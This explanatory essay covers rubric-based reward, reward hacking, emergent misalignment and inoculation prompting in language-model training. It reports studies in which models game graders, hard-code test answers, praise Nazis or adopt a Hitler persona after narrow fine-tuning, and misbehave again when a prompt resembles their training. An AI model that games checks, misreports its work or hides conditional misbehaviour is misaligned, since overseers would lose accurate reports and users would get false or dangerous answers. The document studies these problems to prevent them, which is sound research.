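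One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

Suppose one reply does the arithmetic correctly, calls the condition severe and recommends the full 780 mEq. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but leaves out the calculation. The table shows how a strict and a lenient grader might score the first reply, and how either would score the second:

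| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, strict grader | Full dose, lenient grader | Short, safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
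| Says the acidity is severe and needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The lenient grader gives the first reply full credit for two criteria it only half meets, and the dangerous reply gets the higher reward. Even with the strict grader, the safe reply earns less than half the available reward. A reply that met every criterion would score 1, so training would still favour it most, but the difference in reward between a harmless omission and a dangerous dose depends heavily on the weights and the grader.

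Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Training on these scores improved results by up to 31% relative to training on scores given without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

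A further experiment trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations. Models scored 23.9% when the grader used in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when it had a reference answer. Training with rubrics written by people raised the score to 34.8%, and training with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. When the model wrote its rubrics without the reference answer, the score was only 32.0%, so the experts' knowledge in the reference answers accounted for much of the rubrics' value.

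The larger gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded the replies both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison. A model that had learned to get high scores from this grader would also have done well in that comparison. The science test has fixed answers, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the model learned something useful.

### How models game rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had three more capable models check the results. Every 25 training steps, they measured how much of the credit for newly credited criteria all three checkers rejected, weighting each criterion as the reward does.

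With the weak grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, even though its training reward was still rising.

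The graders' mistakes were much like those of the lenient grader in the bicarbonate example. They gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for a point the reply only implied, or for a related but different point. Each kind made up roughly a third of the mistakes. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but less often.

A better grader can't correct an incomplete rubric. On the medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the reply from the model trained with the strong grader for 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's reply for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by about 1 point for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

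The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a reply for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on the reply being correct or leaving something out. A long reply that mentions everything does well on these rubrics even if some of it is false. Gunjal and colleagues had already noticed that removing the pitfall criteria from their own rubrics made no difference to the result, perhaps because models are poor at guessing which mistakes to warn against.

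The judges without rubrics were also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the loss of factual correctness is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't require outside checkers. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should move closer together as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak grader, they stopped converging at about the point where the checkers' scores stopped rising, even though the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

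Other work tries to prevent the gaming or study it under controlled conditions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its replies to one fixed list. As *RubricArmor* points out, this doesn't repair the rubric, and dropping criteria can't add a missing one about false statements. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair the criteria before training begins. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that using verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. That seems sensible, since a program that checks the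 dose can't mistake 780 for 150.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Some companies also write general principles for all of a model's behaviour, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a way to train a model with feedback based on such principles instead of human ratings of each reply. When choosing reward signals, OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies.

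Unlike a reward model, a published document is open to people outside the company, who can read it, object to it and point out when a model departs from it. It can also give reasons, which may help with cases that nobody listed. But a principle affects training only when something turns it into a number. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but OpenAI's release process didn't test for it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong evaluations to back them up.

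Turning a written principle into a score can also reverse part of its meaning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric gave credit for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.

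Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values, and on rubrics for the opposites of those values. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. They had chosen values likely to increase unwarranted agreement, and randomly chosen values moved it in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, a company could publish "supportive" as a principle, mean it well, and train its model to agree when it shouldn't. To detect this, the company would have to read the grading criteria as well as the principle.

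A single default also has to serve very different people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* identifies this as a separate difficulty, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If a principle is that the model should be both supportive and honest, the grader still has to decide how much of each a particular user needs.

### Whether data can settle what ought to be done

Comparisons and ratings record what people chose. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no amount of such data can determine what an AI system ought to do. Spizzirri starts from David Hume's observation that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Someone who prefers one reply to another may be expressing a moral conviction, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri thinks recording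 more choices wouldn't help.

This argument combines a factual question with a moral one. The factual question is whether a choice was a whim or a conviction, and better data can help answer it. A developer could ask for the person's reasons, correct the misunderstanding and see whether the choice changes. The moral question is whether the conviction is right. Hume's point still holds there, because a million sincere choices can show that people approve of a practice without showing that it is right.

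Developers could reply that they don't need to derive morality from data, because they can assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in the details. Spizzirri answers that this just moves the gap, since assuming, for instance, that a person's values form a utility function is itself a moral commitment. That is true, but moving the gap is useful. Every moral conclusion relies on some premise that the facts didn't supply, and when developers write theirs down, other people can dispute it. Hume's point does mean that no amount of feedback would make such a premise unnecessary.

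Spizzirri adds two problems. The first comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights for them could be correct. The second is that telling a model to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two. A system could keep several objectives without ranking them, but it must still choose when it acts. One answer is that people face the same choices, and that a system fails only when it picks an option that no reasonable weighting would support. Feedback and written principles can help exclude many of those options.

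An AI system can change what its own instructions mean. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get its user's consent before any important action. At first, a "yes" is good evidence of consent. After the assistant has spent years building an emotional bond with the user, the same "yes" may be much weaker evidence. Data from before the bond formed can't show this, because nobody then needed to distinguish approval the assistant had cultivated from other approval.

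This is probably the strongest part of the argument, since it explains how a specification that was right when people wrote it can later become wrong. It is also the easiest part to accept without giving up written objectives. Spizzirri objects only to specifications that no longer change in response to what they govern, and accepts even fixed ones for limited tools that people supervise. Companies can revise their principles and retrain their models, though it is unclear whether they would notice the need in time. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was obvious in ordinary conversations, but a slow change in the meaning of consent might not be.

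### Preferences and the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basic thing that AI systems should satisfy. They begin with the usual model of how people choose:

$$P(c)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here $c$ is a choice, $U$ is the person's utility, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what is best for them. The formula for Alice's reward function and the usual formula for comparing two replies both have this form. This model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If people with three minutes to check an answer are repeatedly misled by confident arguments, fitting the model to their choices will assign those arguments higher utility, as if people valued such arguments.

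A more realistic model of human error would help, but someone has to supply it, because what people want and how they go wrong can't both be inferred from their choices alone. In principle, the same behaviour could come from someone who pursues their preferences or from someone with the opposite preferences who consistently acts against them. Everyone rejects the second explanation because of what they already believe about people.

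Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences aren't basic even for the people who have them, because people form them from reasons and values and change them with time and circumstances. Someone may want praise for a business plan in the evening and hard criticism the next morning, before signing a loan. Adding up the two preferences doesn't settle what an assistant should say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that other systems should meet standards suited to their roles. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

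A defender of preferences can reply that such standards also come from what people want. Negotiators will favour some standards over others, and a user who wants honest criticism has a preference about how the assistant behaves. The defender could also appeal to informed preferences, which would exclude many of the mistakes. There is also a political reason to rely on preferences, since an assistant that follows the standards of its role instead of its user's wishes may become paternalistic. The approach works well enough for narrow tasks, such as choosing between two translations, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept.

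Their proposal still changes what developers ask raters. Asking "Which reply do you prefer?" can encourage raters to reward agreement, while asking "Which reply would a good adviser give to someone about to sign this loan?" makes it easier for them to reward a correction. Raters would still have preferences, but they would be judging the conduct the developer cares about. Someone would then have to turn "good adviser" into criteria, and the medical rubrics show how easily such criteria can reward a reply for mentioning everything an adviser should, without testing whether what it says is true.

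## How the description given in training changes what a model learns

A reward from a rater or a rubric is a number that sets how strongly training reinforces a reply. The reply can be accurately described in many ways, and the number doesn't indicate which description earned the reward. Researchers have found that they can change what a model learns from a reply by changing the prompt that comes with it, without changing the reply or its score.

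### What a reward reinforces

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot wasn't considering the button at the time, there is no obvious reason why training would make it want the button pressed.

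The same reward can strengthen different tendencies. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training reinforces heading for red objects as much as heading for the goal.

The simplest learning rule of the kind Turner discusses shows why. After a model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, training changes its weights $\theta$ by:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

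The gradient term is the direction that makes this reply more likely after this prompt. The reward $R$ and the step size $\eta$ only set how far to move. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of example replies works the same way, with a reward of 1 for every example. Many internal changes would make the reply more likely. The designer's reason for wanting the reply isn't in the formula, but the prompt is, and a developer can rewrite it.

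Turner's larger claim, that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward, is disputed. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner has since said the essay applies only to methods like the one above, and has conceded that language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Neither point affects the narrower claim that a reward doesn't determine which feature of an act it reinforces.

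### Insecure code with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests paired with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

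Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. These models showed no broad misbehaviour on the standard test questions, and neither did models trained on secure code.

The replies were identical, so the difference must come from the requests. Without an explanation in the request, writing the code also means harming someone who trusts the assistant, and training may reinforce a general willingness to do that. When a teacher asks for the code, writing it is ordinary helpfulness. Betley and colleagues explained the difference in much the same way.

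Training replies don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some in models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They conjecture that the models somehow treated the strange answers as a sign of bad intentions.

### How inoculation prompting works

The teaching example suggests a remedy for flawed training data. If a developer can't remove every reply that games its tests, as current models often do, the developer can at least change the request so that the gaming looks like obedience. Tan and colleagues developed this method at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. It has four steps:

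1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, such as code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer.
2. Write an instruction that asks for it, for example that the code should pass the test shown and "fail on all other inputs".
3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, keep the replies as they are, and fine-tune the model.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

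Wichers and colleagues tried this on a small model, Qwen 2 7B, using training solutions that all cheated in this way. The inoculated model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, presumably because it still learned to follow requests and write valid Python. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much less well.

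Similar benefits appeared in three other settings. One used restaurant reviews that always had high scores if they mentioned ambiance and low scores otherwise. Telling the model about this pattern during training made it rely on the pattern less afterwards. The second setting concerned agreement with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the third concerned abusive replies on Reddit.

Tan and colleagues showed that the training prompt can separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. If the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal lettering. When they trained a model on insecure code, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil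 assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, although the model still wrote insecure code.

### Why asking for a behaviour can suppress it

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the training replies less surprising. A model that already expects to answer in Spanish after a certain prompt doesn't have to become a generally Spanish-speaking model to fit the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this idea into a formula. It measures how much an instruction $s$ raises the probability of a reply under the original model $\pi_0$:

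$$A^{s}(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

$C_0$ is the ordinary context and $C_s$ is the context with the instruction. Training acts only on the remainder $r-\beta A^{s}$, where $r$ is the reward that the training data imply in the ordinary context and $\beta$ is a scaling constant.

Suppose 80% of the training solutions cheat, and the original model would cheat 1% of the time normally and 50% of the time when asked to. With $\beta=1$, the instruction to cheat reduces the push towards cheating from $\ln(0.80/0.01)\approx4.4$ to $\ln(0.80/0.50)\approx0.5$, a drop of nearly 90%.

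This account predicts that the instructions that bring out a behaviour most strongly before training will also suppress it best afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could test this. But none of their instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, and the method still worked on it. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in a sample of answers, but the account is probably incomplete.

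The method also requires the developer to know about the behaviour in advance. Small changes in wording can matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed most of the benefit. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked.

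### Generating under one instruction and training under another

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training replies, so an instruction that permits cheating will also produce more of it. Recontextualization avoids this by using different instructions for writing and for learning. Ariana Azarbal and a team that included Turner developed the method in 2025, and Dubiński and colleagues describe how it works. The model writes replies under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and training then treats them as replies to a prompt that permits it:

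$$y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C_{\text{discourage}}),\qquad \Delta\theta=\eta\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C_{\text{permit}})$$

For example, a model might write code under a prompt that tells it not to tailor the code to the tests, then be trained on that code under a prompt that allows tailoring. If the solution is honest, the model learns to be honest even when it has permission to cheat. If the model cheats anyway and earns a high score, the permissive prompt accounts for some of the cheating, as in inoculation. Tan and colleagues report that this can reduce specification gaming without changing the reward.

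They also cite a related study by Azarbal and colleagues in which removing explanatory context had the opposite effect, increasing reward hacking.

Anthropic uses the simpler method, with the same inoculation prompt when the model generates responses and when it trains on them. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported that this method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in realistic reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

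### Prompts that bring the misbehaviour back

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that a model inoculated against insecure code could still misbehave broadly when a later prompt said "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues tested such cases systematically, asking open questions that had nothing to do with the training task. They call the result conditional misalignment, because the model seems well behaved until a prompt resembles its training.

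| Training replies | Text that reframed them | Prompt in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | The user wants it for teaching or another legitimate purpose | Questions presented as preparation for a class | 7.1% misaligned answers |
| Insecure code | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Various system prompts, some of them harmless | Up to 31% misaligned answers |
| Personal answers that match Hitler's biography | "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | The same sentence | Nearly 100% gave the name Hitler |
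| Wrong trivia answers by another model | Answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully | The same instruction | 21.6% misaligned answers |
| Wrong trivia answers by the model itself | Answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully | The same instruction | 11.6% misaligned answers |

The first row qualifies the original finding about teaching. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it did give them to the class version, even though that version included a statement that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors". GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

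The model trained with the "malicious, evil" prompt misbehaved again under instructions as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions didn't cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

In the Hitler experiment, 90 questions about personal matters used an unusual answer format, and 3,000 harmless examples did not. Without inoculation, models that saw the format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation usually reduced this to almost nothing, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was present. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect in some training runs but brought it back in 90% of answers in others.

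Those results depend heavily on the inoculation text. When Dubiński and colleagues changed it to ask for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, only prompts very close to that instruction made the persona reappear.

Training a model on its own answers reduced misbehaviour, but not reliably. For GPT-4.1, it removed the misbehaviour under harmless and opposite versions of the trivia prompt, but not under the original. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. After training on another model's plain answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 3.1% after training on answers with full reasoning.

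These differences may partly explain Anthropic's better results, since its models trained on their own replies and reasoned throughout. Anthropic also tested its models without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues used small fine-tuning experiments, not full reinforcement learning, so their percentages don't measure how much of the problem remains in Claude. Their experiments do show that ordinary test questions can miss it.

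### A belief taught before training

A developer could try to avoid special prompts by teaching the model in advance that a behaviour is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view when challenged, and judged its own hacks more favourably.

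Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The model could pass the tests by, for example, ending the program before they ran or hard-coding the expected answers. Other copies of the model went through the same training without the documents, some with a prompt saying that hacking was acceptable and some without it.

All three kinds of model learned to hack. On tests of broader misbehaviour, where higher scores are worse, models with the inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Models without any protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Models with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the favourable belief appears to have made the misbehaviour worse. Part of the increase was present before reinforcement learning began, and hacking then raised the scores much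 further.

The documents made hacking more likely, and the model learned it faster, but this gave no protection. That result fits poorly with the simplest version of the "less surprising" account. Protection seems to depend on whether an explanation changes what the model associates with the act when training reinforces it. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already strongly associated reward hacking with being misaligned.

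A second experiment supports that idea. It used 19,000 synthetic documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge acts by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. When a model trained on these documents learned to hack, it also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Synthetic documents could therefore create a new association that affected later learning, but they didn't override an existing one.

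The evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and much larger document collections might work better. That matters for companies that train models on written principles, because a model can repeat a principle convincingly without the principle controlling what it learns next. Inoculation prompts don't always help either. Jose and Stastny cite an earlier replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit.

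### A label that users cannot type

If a model learns to misbehave in response to an English sentence, any user can trigger the misbehaviour by typing that sentence. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the sentence with a new token, a unit of text that a model reads. They kept the model's other weights fixed and taught it the token's meaning from about a thousand pairs of answers, such as reckless and sensible advice on extreme sports. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before release.

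The comparison used an English label with an improved method from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which adds clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that negate the inoculation text. Typing the English label still produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time on the main tasks, excluding cases where the comparison was uninformative. With the new token, the same typed prompts produced them at most 8% of the time. For Qwen on sports questions, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

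Deleting the token hides the behaviour without removing it, since the reckless advice returned when Africa and Holmes restored the token. The token also had to be taught a meaning first. When they skipped that stage and gave the token the internal representation of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the behaviour back in two of the three models. The method failed for harassment and for agreement with wrong answers, and one model lost some of the useful behaviour it was supposed to keep.

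In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to give a new token its meaning. The documents described AI systems that behaved badly in a special "quarantine" mode and normally elsewhere. A model with 120 billion parameters then learned to give risky advice under a prompt that placed it in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model trained with the same prompt but without the documents. This fits Jose and Stastny's finding that documents can create new associations.

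However, an ordinary inoculation prompt reduced risky advice further, and the benefit didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Prompts similar in meaning to the training prompt also brought back some misbehaviour without the token.

### Meaning or wording

The meaning of a training description affects what a model learns. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a successful inoculation prompt but left out the claim that the model's code often contains a subtle error, and it did not inoculate the model. In another experiment, they first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against speaking Spanish about as well as a direct instruction.

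*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from models trained with a description of the evaluator in each prompt. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. The reward often favored agreeing with wrong answers, and a label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was impossible to sway, a setting the model had never seen in training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels and 47.9% for models trained without labels. Shuffling the labels didn't change their wording, so the gain must have come from the information the correct labels gave about the reward. Three of the nine training runs showed no such improvement.

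Yet a model that fully applied the meaning of its training prompt wouldn't adopt an unexpected character when told never to do so. The trivia experiment is an even clearer case. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer everything except trivia truthfully and helpfully, but when the same prompt later came with other questions, the model sometimes gave misaligned answers.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what prompts that trigger misaligned answers after inoculation have in common. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against several kinds of bad advice and then tried many system prompts. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal state just before it answered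 and compared it with the average state during inoculated training.

This internal similarity predicted how strongly a prompt would revive the misbehaviour, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Text similarity between the prompts, measured by a separate language model, gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. For a harmless habit, writing in capitals, the correlation was at least 0.90 for internal similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

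The trigger therefore seems to be closer to any instruction the model represents similarly to the one used in training. This can include the opposite instruction, because both concern the same subject, so the trigger is neither the exact wording nor the meaning a careful reader would find. Training on inoculated examples alone doesn't teach the model to separate the two instructions, because the opposite one never appears with good behaviour. The clean examples in *Don't Inoculate Everything* supply that contrast.

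Kwon and colleagues found a correlation but didn't alter the internal states to see whether the misbehaviour changed. Even so, a developer has access to the model and its inoculation prompts, and could use the same comparison to choose which prompts to test before release.
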